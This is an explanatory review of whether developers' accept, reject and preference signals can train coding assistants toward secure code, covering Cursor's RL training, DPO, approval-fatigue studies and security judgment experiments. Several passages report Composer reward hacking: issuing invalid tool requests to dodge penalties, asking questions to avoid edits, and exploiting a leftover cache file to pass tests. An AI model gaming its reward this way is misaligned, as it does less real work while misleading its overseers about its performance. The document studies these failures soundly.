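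A Semgrep finding may be a false alarm. Two rules produced 46% of the findings. One, with 33%, flags build scripts that fetch outside code by a version label, because the label's owner could later attach it to different code. This risk is real but less direct than SQL injection. The other, with 13%, flags JavaScript that joins file paths without cleaning the input, which is harmless if no outsider controls that input. Some findings were more serious. For example, an agent built a system command from text that a user could supply, so an attacker could have added their own commands.

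Counting findings per line may also make human-written code look safer than it is. The rate across all commits was 0.13, only just above the human-only rate. Allowing for rounding, vibe-coded commits can therefore have supplied no more than about 6% of the lines, even though they came from 41% of the sessions, so the other commits must be far larger on average. If some of those consist of imported libraries or automatically generated files, they would add many lines but few findings.

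Developers also chose when to let the agent write everything. They may do so more often for new web applications, which have more ways to go wrong, than for small changes to established code. All the developers had agreed to publish their logs, and about 16% of the sessions came from Entire.io's own project. The fourfold gap is a good reason to investigate vibe coding, but it doesn't measure how much less secure the same developer's code would be if an agent wrote it.

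### Approving an agent's actions

Agents also ask users for decisions while they work. By default, at the time of the studies below, Claude Code needed the user's permission to run a command or change a file, though users could turn these prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (McCain, Millar and colleagues, 2026) examined how users' choices change with experience. The news site The Decoder reports that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it roughly 750 times did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps, compared with 5% for new users.

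Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy. Users who approve every action in advance can stop a bad one without interrupting the agent, while users who let it run have to interrupt, so fewer approvals don't necessarily mean less oversight. McCain and colleagues think trust builds gradually, but they caution that manual approval was the default, so some of the change may come from users adjusting the settings as they learn the product. People who go on to use an agent 750 times may also have trusted it more from the start. Interruptions, like pushback, could also be about anything, not just security.

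Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic blames "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. But most of the commands were probably harmless, and a careful user would have approved those too.

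To see whether people were paying attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Just 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than usual. Anthropic was also making a case for replacing the prompts with an automatic check, which became the default on most individual and team plans in August. Even so, the result suggests that inattention explains part of the high approval rate. The study tested commands, though, and people may read code either more or less carefully than they read commands.

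Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presented for approval. Similarly, in the SWE-chat logs, the agent had just finished a plan in almost 15% of the turns that developers interrupted, although finishing a plan makes up only 0.1% of all agent actions. Developers evidently object when they are deciding what to build. But a plan to "fetch the records from the server" would not normally reveal that the code will skip the certificate check.

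### Merging agents' pull requests

In many projects, maintainers also decide whether code goes into use. They can review a proposed change, called a pull request, then merge it or turn it down. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, studied 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents made to popular GitHub projects between late 2024 and September 2025. They searched the titles and descriptions for security terms, read the 2,598 matches, and confirmed 1,293 as security-related. These requests were meant to improve security, for instance by fixing a known flaw or strengthening a login system. The study therefore shows how maintainers treat security work, but not whether they notice weaknesses in other changes.

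Maintainers merged 61.5% of the security-related requests that reached a decision, compared with 77.3% of the others. Most of this gap has causes other than special caution about security. Siddiq and colleagues sorted the requests by the length of their descriptions, as a rough measure of size. Among those with short or medium descriptions, maintainers merged about 86% of the security-related requests and 84% of the rest. They merged security-related requests less often than others only when the descriptions were long, at 53.4% against 60.2%. Three-quarters of all security-related requests had long descriptions.

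The mix of agents also affects the overall gap in merge rates between security-related requests and others. OpenAI's Codex made about two-thirds of all requests but few of the security-related ones, and maintainers merged about 86% of its requests of either kind. The overall gap is 15.8 percentage points, larger than the gap for any single agent. It was 15.0 points for Claude Code and 5.9 for Copilot, while Codex and Cursor had slightly higher merge rates for security-related requests than for others.

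Maintainers spent more effort on security work. Security-related requests received an average of 2.5 comments, compared with 1.0 for other requests. Among long requests, the security-related ones took a median of 16.5 hours to close, compared with 5.7 hours for the rest. Maintainers also merged security requests more often when people wrote them (79.2% in the same projects), although this comparison does not adjust for size.

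The ordinary requests probably matter more for the spread of insecure code. Half of them closed within about seven minutes, which left a reviewer little time to find a weakness, and nothing in the title or description would have pointed to security. Some developers may have checked the code before the agent opened the request, so it may have received more than seven minutes of review.

### What developers say they check

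Logs don't record what people look for when they review code. In *Tab, Tab, Bug*, Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers about next edit suggestions, a newer form of inline completion that predicts the developer's next change, sometimes in a different file. Developers accept a suggestion by pressing Tab. The researchers recruited through a large international IT company and a US university, received 385 responses, and kept 269 after removing people who failed an attention check. About 64% of the 269 were professional developers.

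Most respondents (57.2%) said they mainly checked whether the code's logic worked, while 12.3% said they checked its security and 14.9% relied only on running tests. The percentages suggest that people had to pick one answer, so those who didn't pick security may still check it sometimes. Even so, 12.3% is low for this group, because it amounts to only 33 people and 88 respondents gave cybersecurity as their main field. Most of those specialists must therefore have given a different answer.

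Only 28.6% of the developers said they always reviewed suggestions thoroughly, and 32.0% said they skimmed them or rarely looked closely. Although 81.1% said they had seen the tool suggest insecure code, 55.0% accepted suggestions because the code looked clean. Many of these developers, then, know about the risk but don't make security their main check.

All these figures are self-reported. Developers may exaggerate how carefully they review code, particularly when a survey reaches them through their employer, and nobody checked whether the suggestions they remembered as insecure really were. In the laboratory trials, people often misjudged the security of code they had just written.

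In the same paper, Lyu and colleagues report a 69% "acceptance rate" for insecure edits that follow a run of good suggestions, but no developers took part in that test. The researchers fed one model scripted sequences of edits designed to provoke mistakes and counted how often its next suggestion was insecure. The 69% is therefore closer to w than to a_w.

### What engineers did when researchers watched

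In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) compared what engineers say with what they do. The researchers interviewed 15 professional software engineers, most early in their careers, and then watched 14 of them code with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The engineers could choose to add a way for users to update their profiles, start a new project, or fix a bug that mixed up different people's uploaded files. Each task raised security issues, but the instructions didn't mention them.

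In the interviews, most engineers rated their trust in AI tools between 4 and 7 out of 10, and several described specific weaknesses they had caught in the tools' code. Some said they reviewed code more carefully when it was going into production. One admitted to becoming "lazy with AI tools" and no longer reading the code line by line.

None of the 14 engineers mentioned security in their first coding prompt, even though they had just been talking about it. (One passage in the paper says 12 of the 14 left it out, but the abstract and several other passages say all of them did.) Only two found security problems that the task had not pointed out. One read the profile code and saw that it accepted the user ID in each request without checking it, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other finished the task and then asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and the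 assistant pointed out a way to overload the server that the engineer had not considered.

The other 12 either didn't review the code for security or said they were happy with code that still had weaknesses. Bappy and colleagues do not say how many were in each group, so the study gives no acceptance rate for weak code. The two who found problems differed in how much experience they had and when in their careers they started using AI.

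The study observed 14 people doing set tasks, so it can't show how common this behavior is. The setting may also have made people less careful, since one engineer was satisfied with the result but said "in actual job life, I wouldn't be". But the interview had just reminded them about security, which should have made them more careful than usual. If an assistant's maker had been recording their reactions, it would have counted several engineers as satisfied with insecure code.

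## How accepting and rejecting code becomes a training signal

Some companies record such reactions and train on them. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has published unusually detailed accounts of how it does this. Its completion feature, Tab, is trained on whether developers accept each suggestion, and its coding agent, Composer, on how users respond to its work. A third method uses pairs of outputs, with the better one labeled, to train a reward model or run DPO. The published accounts report whether training on such signals changes a model and, in most cases, whether developers then accept more of its output, but not whether the accepted code is secure.

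### Cursor Tab: accepts and rejects

Cursor's Tab model predicts a developer's next edit each time they type a character or move the cursor. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that it handles more than 400 million requests a day. Wrong suggestions distract people, so Cursor wanted a model that would show nothing when the developer was unlikely to accept a suggestion.

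One way to use developers' accept and reject decisions is to filter the model's suggestions. Jackson and colleagues describe an outside analysis of GitHub Copilot in 2022 that found a small statistical model acting as a filter. It scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. JetBrains (2025) describes a similar filter, trained on anonymised logs, that runs on the developer's own machine. Filtering changes which suggestions developers see without changing the model that writes them.

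Cursor trained the model itself, using a policy gradient method. In this form of reinforcement learning, the model tries varied actions, each outcome earns a number called a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. In a simplified version of Cursor's scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If developers accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is

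0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive when p is above 25%, so the model gets the most reward by showing only suggestions that clear that threshold. The real reward also depends on a suggestion's size and on jumps to other places in the code.

As a hypothetical example, suppose Tab can suggest a secure version of a line, which developers accept 40% of the time, or a weak version, which they accept 46% of the time. The expected rewards are 0.15 and 0.21. Training on this reward alone pushes the model toward the weak version, and the model scores highest by suggesting it every time. If developers accept both versions equally often, the rewards are equal and nothing in the training favors security. If they accept the secure version only 20% of the time, its expected reward is −0.05, and the model scores better by showing nothing than by suggesting it.

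A popular product can collect enough data to detect a gap as small as six percentage points. A researcher would need just over 1,000 suggestions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size at the usual 5% significance level. Training is noisier than a planned experiment and might need many more, but Tab handles hundreds of millions of requests a day.

The signal also depends on who gives it. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to involve developers and projects with high past acceptance, and older versions of the editor. A model that used such information predicted whether developers would accept a suggestion, before they saw it, with 92% accuracy on a balanced dataset.

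A developer who accepts nearly everything rewards weak and secure code alike, so only people who reject weak code can push the assistant toward security, and there may be too few of them. In another invented case, 80% of developers ignore security and accept half of the weak suggestions, while the other 20% check for it and accept only a tenth. Both groups accept 40% of secure suggestions. Overall, developers accept 42% of weak suggestions, so the reward still slightly favors weak code.

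Policy gradient training needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases new versions to users throughout the day. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson and colleagues report that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and has a 28% higher acceptance rate.

These two figures nearly cancel out (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If developers accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of 79 from the new one. The whole gain could therefore come from withholding suggestions that developers would have rejected anyway. The effect on security depends on which suggestions the model dropped or replaced. If it dropped insecure suggestions that careful developers already rejected, the accepted code would not change. If it replaced awkward but secure suggestions with smoother,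 less secure ones, the accepted code would become less secure. The acceptance rate could rise by the same amount in both cases.

### Composer: kept edits and dissatisfied replies

Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding sessions. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), this training rewards code that is correct, is concise and follows good engineering practice, with extra rewards for coding style and communication. Because people are harder to simulate than computers, Cursor also trains Composer on real sessions, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

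Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' interactions with the current version. Cursor converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it to catch anything that has become worse, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues do not list every response that counts, but they report two from an A/B test, in which different users get different versions. With the newly trained version of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Response times also fell by 10.3%, which may have pleased users regardless of the code's quality.

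Keeping an edit is better evidence than pressing Tab because the developer has had more time to look at and run the code. But running the code can still lead the developer to prefer the less secure version, as in the Requests example.

Tencent has tried a more direct way of learning from kept code in its assistant CodeBuddy. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records the text on either side of the cursor when the assistant makes a suggestion. Once the developer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, the system treats the code now between those two pieces of text as the correct completion. A language model trims this code to a suitable length, and another check removes broken code, malicious patterns and hard-coded passwords. The researchers trained a completion model to reproduce about 50,000 of these completions.

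Inside the company, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months. Among outside users, it was 25.0% with the earlier model and 37.6% with the new one. The internal figures come from different months, so changes in who used the tool or what they were writing may have contributed to the increase.

This method can teach the model security if developers fix weaknesses before they move on. The model learns from the code a developer keeps, so it gets a secure example if they replace `verify=False` with the path to the company's certificate file and an insecure one if they don't. Dong and colleagues warn more generally that the final code may be a developer's temporary "compromise", such as a quick hack. The check for passwords removes one common weakness from the training data, but they don't report how secure the model's suggestions were before or after training.

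Models can also find ways to earn reward without doing what their makers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues describe an example from Composer. Cursor originally threw out training examples in which the model made an invalid tool request, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by counting those attempts as failures.

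In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by not editing. It began asking users clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Asking is often sensible, but the reward gave Composer no incentive to stop asking and write the code. Without a correction, the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

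In both cases the model became less useful or did less work, and Cursor could measure that. Weak code that runs would be harder to catch this way, because it would tend to raise the share of edits that users keep and reduce complaints, as a real improvement would.

### Pairs: the reward model and DPO

In standard RLHF, people compare answers. Barry Dong of the company Augment Code (*Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors*, 2024) writes that choosing between two options side by side works in chat but disrupts programming. Hired labellers are slow, since a person may need a day to learn enough about a large codebase to judge a single suggestion. Augment therefore trained its reward model on developers' ordinary editing, using its own staff's work and data from users who had opted in. *Copilot Arena*, a research project that did put paired suggestions into the editor, served more than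 4.5 million suggestions and collected about 11,000 judgements, which it used to rank models.

To turn such choices into rewards, engineers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each output a score r and assumes that the chance of a person preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%. Solving for the difference gives

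r_A − r_B = ln[P / (1 − P)]

In an invented example, people shown a weak and a secure version of the same code choose the weak one 54% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices perfectly would score the weak version higher by ln(0.54 / 0.46), or about 0.16.

Reinforcement learning then raises the model's average score, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The penalty is a number β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the new model's output probabilities differ from the old ones. Cursor includes a KL term in Composer 2's main training, for example. The best trade-off between score and penalty gives each output a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β). For two versions of the same code, this means

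new odds of weak code = old odds × e^(reward gap / β)

Suppose the model starts by writing the weak version 30% of the time (odds of 0.43) and β is 0.1. The reward gap of 0.16 multiplies the odds by about 5, to 2.13, so the weak share rises to about 68%. Although people were almost evenly split between the two versions, the trained model writes the weak one more than twice as often as the secure one. The table shows the result for other values of β, starting from the same 30%.

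| β | 54% of people prefer the weak version | No preference | 54% prefer the secure version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 30% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 49% | 30% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 68% | 30% | 8% |
| 0.05 | 91% | 30% | 2% |

A lower β lets the model move further from its starting point, so the same preference has a larger effect. This helps security if people even slightly prefer secure code, so it matters a lot whether they notice the weakness. Seeing two versions side by side might help them notice it, because only one contains the setting that turns off the check.

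These figures describe the optimal solution to the training problem, and real training may stop well short of it. The reward model also has to detect the same weakness across many programs, and it may learn a rougher rule, such as preferring shorter code. DPO has the same optimum in theory.

JetBrains used DPO to train Mellum, a family of completion models for its code editors. In *Mellum*, Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues (2025) explain that an earlier version tended to write long, hard-to-read code and sometimes filled an empty function with a placeholder. They had the model produce several completions for the same piece of code, labelled each one good or bad, and trained the model on pairs of good and bad completions.

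A language model did the labelling, although the paper's abstract describes the method as using "feedback from real-world scenarios". The researchers mention users' data only as a possible later addition. Mellum is therefore an example of DPO working in a commercial completion tool, but not of preference tuning on developers' choices.

After DPO, Mellum's completions were closer to what programmers had written. On JetBrains' own measure, which counts matching lines up to the first mismatch, the multi-language model's score rose from 0.63 to 0.69. Exact matches rose from 30% to 43%. But on HumanEval-Infilling, a public benchmark that runs the completed code against tests, the same model's score fell slightly, from 55.9% to 53.8%. Training for readable, compact code doesn't necessarily improve other qualities. Pavlichenko and colleagues did not measure security. They compared Mellum's acceptance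 rates with those of a much smaller model that runs on users' computers, so the effect of DPO on acceptance is unknown.

### What the acceptance figures leave out

GitHub has also used reinforcement learning to improve Copilot, with rewards it defined itself. For ordinary completions, GitHub's *The road to better completions* lists the goals as quality, relevance and helpfulness, which include whether the code compiles and fits the file. For next edit suggestions, GitHub had a large language model grade each edit on correctness and how easy the change was to read. In both cases, developers' reactions helped decide which version to release.

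| System | Source of the training signal | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Acceptance rate up 28%, suggestions down 21% |
| Composer 1.5 | Users' responses to the agent | Kept edits up 2.28%, dissatisfied replies down 3.13% |
| CodeBuddy | Code that developers left in place | Acceptance rate from 25.7% to 35.7% |
| Copilot completions | Rewards for quality, relevance and helpfulness | Acceptance rate up 12%, accepted and retained characters up 20% |
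| Copilot next edits (November 2025) | Grades from a language model | Acceptance rate up 26.5%, suggestions shown down 24.5% |

None of these accounts reports whether the accepted code had more or fewer security weaknesses afterwards, though the omission isn't evidence of harm.

GitHub warns against relying on the acceptance rate. It originally tuned Copilot for the highest rate possible, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It added other measures, including how many accepted characters developers keep. In an early attempt to train the new model, the model produced longer completions padded with comments, and GitHub had to penalise unnecessary comments.

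Companies that run A/B tests already give two versions of a model to different users. With little extra work, they could run the same static analysis on the code each group accepts to estimate whether the weak share of accepted code had changed. Scanning the rejected suggestions as well would give a_w and a_s. Privacy rules can prevent this. JetBrains, for example, does not store users' code, so it cannot examine bad suggestions afterward.

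Code completions are often fragments, which makes them hard to test. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a review of more than 50 papers on reinforcement learning for software, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) note that developers of completion models often can't run the output to test it, so they rely on substitutes such as similarity to existing code or learned preferences. An agent's finished change is easier to run, but it can pass tests and still be insecure.

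### Flaws that surface months later

Cursor argues that training on real use helps prevent its models from cheating. In a simulated task, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are trying to get things done and are "less forgiving", so each attempt to game the reward works like a bug report. If the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it must be better.

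Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what the deleted code had looked like. The tests would have passed, and Cursor discovered this only through separate monitoring. The same shortcut wouldn't work when a real user asks for a new feature, because there is no deleted version to find.

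The argument holds for faults that users run into and for security flaws that someone catches quickly, for instance when a scanner flags an edit and the developer removes it before the reward is calculated. But it assumes that users discover the problem in time to respond. Composer's users typically give feedback within an hour of an edit. Tab's reward depends on an immediate decision, and Dong and colleagues follow code for minutes to hours.

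Security flaws can last far longer. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) scanned code before and after 302,600 commits by AI tools in 6,299 public projects, then checked whether each new problem was still in the latest version. About 23% of the problems remained, and the figure was the same for those more than nine months old. Almost nine in ten concerned tidiness or maintenance, so the rate for security flaws alone could be quite different. The tools introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed.

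Code with such flaws can work normally until someone attacks it or a server stops responding. In a Microsoft project, Copilot wrote a database query that inserted a table name supplied by the user, which could allow SQL injection. The code stayed there for several weeks before a maintainer rewrote it. In another project, in December 2024, the coding agent Devin used the Requests library without setting a time limit, so the program could wait forever if a server didn't reply. The problem was still there when the researchers checked in 2026.

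Older research is consistent with this. *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) cites a 2021 analysis of open-source JavaScript projects in which vulnerabilities lasted 511 days on average. Cursor could run its five-hour training cycle about 2,450 times in that period, and any reward for accepting the flawed code would have entered training near the start of it.

Public reports of flaws in AI-written code are also increasing. Georgia Tech researchers count the entries in the CVE list, a public register of known vulnerabilities, that they can trace to AI-generated code. They found six in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March, according to InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The rise may partly reflect more AI-written code or better tracing, but in each case the code was already in a project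 before the flaw became public.

A company could try to use this late information in training, but the fast methods described here are poorly suited to it. They work best on data from the current model, and after several months the model that wrote the flawed code would be long out of date. Someone would also have to work out which suggestion caused the flaw after many people had edited the code. Dong and colleagues call this a significant challenge even for tasks that last days or weeks. The developer who fixes the flaw may not be the one who accepted it and may use a different assistant, in which case the first company's logs would still indicate that the user was satisfied.

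## Whether human preferences register code security

Preference tuning can teach a model to write secure code only if people's choices favour secure code. Suppose a developer compares two versions of the Requests script and picks the one with `verify=False`. They may not have noticed that this setting turns off the certificate check, or they may have noticed and not minded. They may also have picked that version for another reason, perhaps because it ran on the first attempt.

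The remedy depends on why people prefer the less secure code. If they can't see the weakness, someone else or a tool such as a scanner needs to point it out. If they know about it and don't care, a warning would do little, so the assistant's maker would have to reward security separately. If they choose the weak version because it runs, the maker could collect choices between versions that both run, so that the weak one loses that advantage.

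### Developers asked which code is more secure

*Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct test of whether people can tell secure code from vulnerable code. The researchers began with 351 Python vulnerabilities detected by security analysers. They had GPT-4o fix the code and reran the analysers to confirm each fix, which gave them 207 pairs of vulnerable and secure versions. GPT-4o also wrote a neutral description of each task, because the original descriptions sometimes specified the insecure method by name. The researchers built similar pairs for correctness, where one version fails its tests, and for efficiency, where one version makes the processor do more work.

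Eighteen developers judged the pairs, three to each pair. Two-thirds had computer science degrees, and about 95% had programmed for more than two years. On average, a developer spent nine minutes on a security or efficiency pair and just under seven on a correctness pair. On security, developers rated their confidence "high" in 81% of judgments and "very high" in the rest.

Their majority verdicts nevertheless scored only 59.7% on security, compared with 84.9% on correctness and 74.9% on efficiency. Guessing would score 50%.

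The security score is low mainly because the developers rated 73.9% of the pairs as equally secure. Every pair had a right answer, but the researchers gave half a point for a tie. Working backwards from the scores and the share of ties gives this breakdown:

| Property | Pairs | Right | Tied | Wrong | Score | Right when they chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 660 | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 84.9% | 93% |
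| Efficiency | 352 | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 74.9% | 78% |
| Security | 207 | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 59.7% | 87% |

On security, the developers answered "tie" about 153 times, chose correctly about 47 times and chose wrongly about seven times. When they saw a difference, they were usually right, and more often than on efficiency. The result is therefore evidence that they missed weaknesses, not that they preferred insecure code.

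Developers sometimes agreed on the wrong answer. In one pair, all three developers preferred the vulnerable version. Both versions run a system command to look up a process by its ID. The vulnerable version uses `os.popen`, which passes the command to the system's shell. An attacker who entered `$(rm -rf *)` as the ID could make the shell delete files. The secure version uses `subprocess.run`, which treats the same input as plain text.

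Some of the ties may have been reasonable. The vulnerability labels came from the analysers, but as with `verify=False`, the danger can depend on where the code is used. One vulnerable version uses SHA-1, an outdated way of computing a short fingerprint of data, and the fixed version uses the stronger SHA-256. A developer who assumed the program only needed to spot duplicate files could reasonably rate the two versions as equal.

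### How models did on the same pairs

Most of the larger language models got nearly every security pair right. Mistral Large 2 scored 99.5%, Llama 3.1 405B scored 99.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 98.1%, so the code usually contained enough information to find the weakness. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 71.3%, largely because it often called both versions equally insecure, which also earned half a point. The developers did much better than the models on correctness, where the best model scored 68.9%. All these models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable.

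The models' prompt stated that security was the criterion. Liu and colleagues also trained smaller models to choose between two pieces of code. The training pairs came from past code changes and from one model's corrections of another's work, so this was not preference tuning on developers' choices. With security as the stated criterion, one of these models chose the secure version 95.2% of the time and another 91.8%. When the researchers left the criterion out, these figures fell to 82.6% and 73.9%.

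Models that could recognise secure code chose it less often when they weren't asked to. Developers may do the same, but the study didn't test them on these pairs without the security question. A company could avoid the problem by scoring security separately. *Themis* (2026), for example, describes a reward model for code with a separate criterion called "security hardness".

The wording of the task also mattered. The original description of the SHA-1 task specified a "SHA1 hash", and the model DeepSeek V2.5 preferred the vulnerable version because it matched the request. Developers may likewise favour the answer that matches their request.

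### What breaks the tie

Developers who see no difference in security between suggestions choose for other reasons. If those choices were random, the developers in this study would have chosen the secure version about 60% of the time overall. Training on all the choices would then favour secure code, because training can amplify even a small preference.

The result could easily reverse if the weak version looked better. The developers wrongly preferred it in 3.4% of pairs and saw no difference in 73.9%. If some visible advantage led them to pick it in more than 63% of the tied pairs, they would choose it in over half of all pairs (3.4% + 0.63 × 73.9% ≈ 50%). The effect of preference tuning on security may therefore depend on which visible traits people like and whether weak code tends to have them.

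Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, studied four such traits:

- how heavily the code is commented
- how far it is split into small functions
- how much time and memory it needs
- how easy it is to read

The researchers first surveyed 25 software engineers, who on average rated all four traits important but said the right choice depends on the project. They then assembled 2,944 pairs of Python programs that did the same job but differed in one trait. They hired 73 people with software engineering experience and computer science degrees to say which version they would choose in their daily work. Three of these people rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second).

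The experts' ratings differed widely. Two experts rating the same pair were 1.74 points apart on average, compared with 1.94 points if they had picked numbers at random. They differed most on commenting (1.93 points) and least on readability (1.49). Their written explanations show some of what they valued. One expert wrote that "clarity and simplicity are usually preferable" in daily work. Another, comparing two programs chosen for their difference in speed and memory use, praised the comments in one of them.

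Such disagreement could help security. If half of developers like heavily commented code and half dislike it, their choices on that trait roughly cancel out when a company pools them, and the few people who notice a security weakness could determine which version is preferred overall. Choices wouldn't cancel out on a trait that nearly everyone wants, such as code that runs. The study couldn't measure how strongly developers prefer working code, because both versions in each pair were meant to work. It also didn't cover security, which Mokhova and colleagues list among the traits left for future research.

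### Votes from real use

Ratings in a study may differ from the choices people make while working. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) studied about 500 real choices from each of three settings, which were code completion, chat and requested edits. A language model and three engineers described how the two options differed in samples of these choices. The researchers then estimated how much each difference influenced people's choices and compared the results with those for language models acting as judges.

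In completions and edits, people valued clear, explicit code more than the model judges did. In chat, they preferred shorter explanations than the judges did. In one example from the paper, a developer chose an edit with more comments, while the model judge chose one that handled errors more robustly. This is only one example, but it suggests a possible security risk, since the checks that make code robust can also stop some attacks.

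Mittal and colleagues grouped the differences into 16 themes, including clarity, conciseness and error handling, but not security. This is weak evidence that people ignore security, because the samples were small and few pairs may have differed in security. It would also be hard to find a trait that nobody noticed, at least from the engineers' comments.

The completion choices came from *Copilot Arena*, whose 1,642 users voted by accepting one of two suggestions. Half of the votes came within seven seconds of the suggestions appearing. The developers in Liu and colleagues' study spent nine minutes on each security pair and knew what to look for, but still saw no difference in most pairs. People who vote within seconds are unlikely to do better, although completions are shorter and the users knew their own projects.

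Seeing the code run gives people more to judge. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where users see two models' programs running side by side, try them out and vote, and it analyses 4,731 of these votes. Users could also judge aspects such as correctness, efficiency, maintainability and interface design separately, but the paper doesn't list security among them. In 72% of recorded sessions, users tested the programs for 30 seconds or less.

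The votes were fairly consistent. Two experienced programmers re-judged 470 of the comparisons and agreed with the original votes 80% and 86% of the time. But they too chose the program they preferred after trying both, so their agreement doesn't show that anyone noticed security weaknesses. Running a program can even make the less secure version look better, as in the Requests example.

Neither project appears to have checked whether users' votes favoured secure code. Researchers could do this by scanning both versions in each pair for security weaknesses, keeping the pairs in which only one version has a weakness, and counting how often users chose the version with the weakness. They would need about 1,200 such pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 54% to 46% preference at the usual 5% significance level.

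The existing collections are not ideal for this. Zhuo and colleagues published the votes they collected, but they instructed the models to write self-contained programs, and more than half of the requests were for web pages or games. Few of these programs are likely to handle passwords or company data. Copilot Arena's suggestions were for people's actual projects, but the researchers released only a small, hand-picked set of examples to protect users' privacy.

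### Which explanation the evidence supports

There is good evidence that people often cannot see security weaknesses in code. Developers in the study by Liu and colleagues were asked a direct question and had plenty of time to compare only two short pieces of code, yet they missed most of the differences. In the trial by Mousavi and colleagues, most developers believed their insecure programs were secure. The Liu study had only eighteen people judging isolated snippets, so it can't establish how often developers miss weaknesses at work, but conditions there are mostly harder, with more code to read and less time.

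It is much less clear how often people see a weakness and don't care. Liu and colleagues couldn't test this because they asked developers which version was more secure, not which one they would use. In Lyu and colleagues' survey, most developers said they had seen insecure suggestions, but few made security their main check. The others could be indifferent, or they could be relying on a colleague or a scanner to catch problems later.

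The evidence partly supports the idea that people choose less secure code because they like some other trait it has. People choose code for its clarity, brevity or apparent behaviour, but none of these studies measured whether code with those traits is less secure. That probably depends on the type of weakness. A database query that guards against SQL injection can be as short and clear as one that doesn't, so preferring simple code would do no harm there. Fixing the certificate error securely takes an extra file and step, so the same preference would favour `verify=False`.

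These explanations can also apply together, since developers who can't see a weakness have to choose on some other basis. An experiment could separate them by asking developers whether they would use a secure or a weak version of the same code. One group would see only the code, a second would also see a note explaining the weakness, and a third would see the note with versions that were equally short and ran equally well. If the note alone led most developers to choose the secure version, the main problem would be that they couldn't see the weakness. If most chose it only when the versions were otherwise equal, they were knowingly trading security for convenience. If they still chose the weak version about half the time, they didn't care about the difference, and no amount of their feedback would teach a model to avoid the weakness.

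## What preference tuning does to the code a model writes

Training a model on the choices of developers who overlook weaknesses could raise, lower or not change w, the share of the model's suggestions that are weak. A direct test would give the same coding tasks to one model at three stages: as a base model, after instruction tuning and after preference tuning. Searches of research preprints found comparisons of the first two stages, but none that included ordinary preference tuning. Estimates of its effect on w therefore rest on less direct evidence.

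### Before and after instruction tuning

In *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, He, Vero and colleagues (2024) tested six small open models before and after ordinary instruction tuning. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of 60 tasks that carried a known security risk. The researchers discarded programs that didn't parse or compile and used CodeQL to check the rest for the weakness associated with the task.

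| Model | Secure code, base model | Secure code, after instruction tuning | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 55.6% | 62.9% | +7.3 |
| StarCoder-3B | 60.3% | 68.3% | +8.0 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.0% | 66.6% | +9.6 |
| Phi-2 | 67.1% | 69.9% | +2.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.8% | 59.2% | +3.4 |
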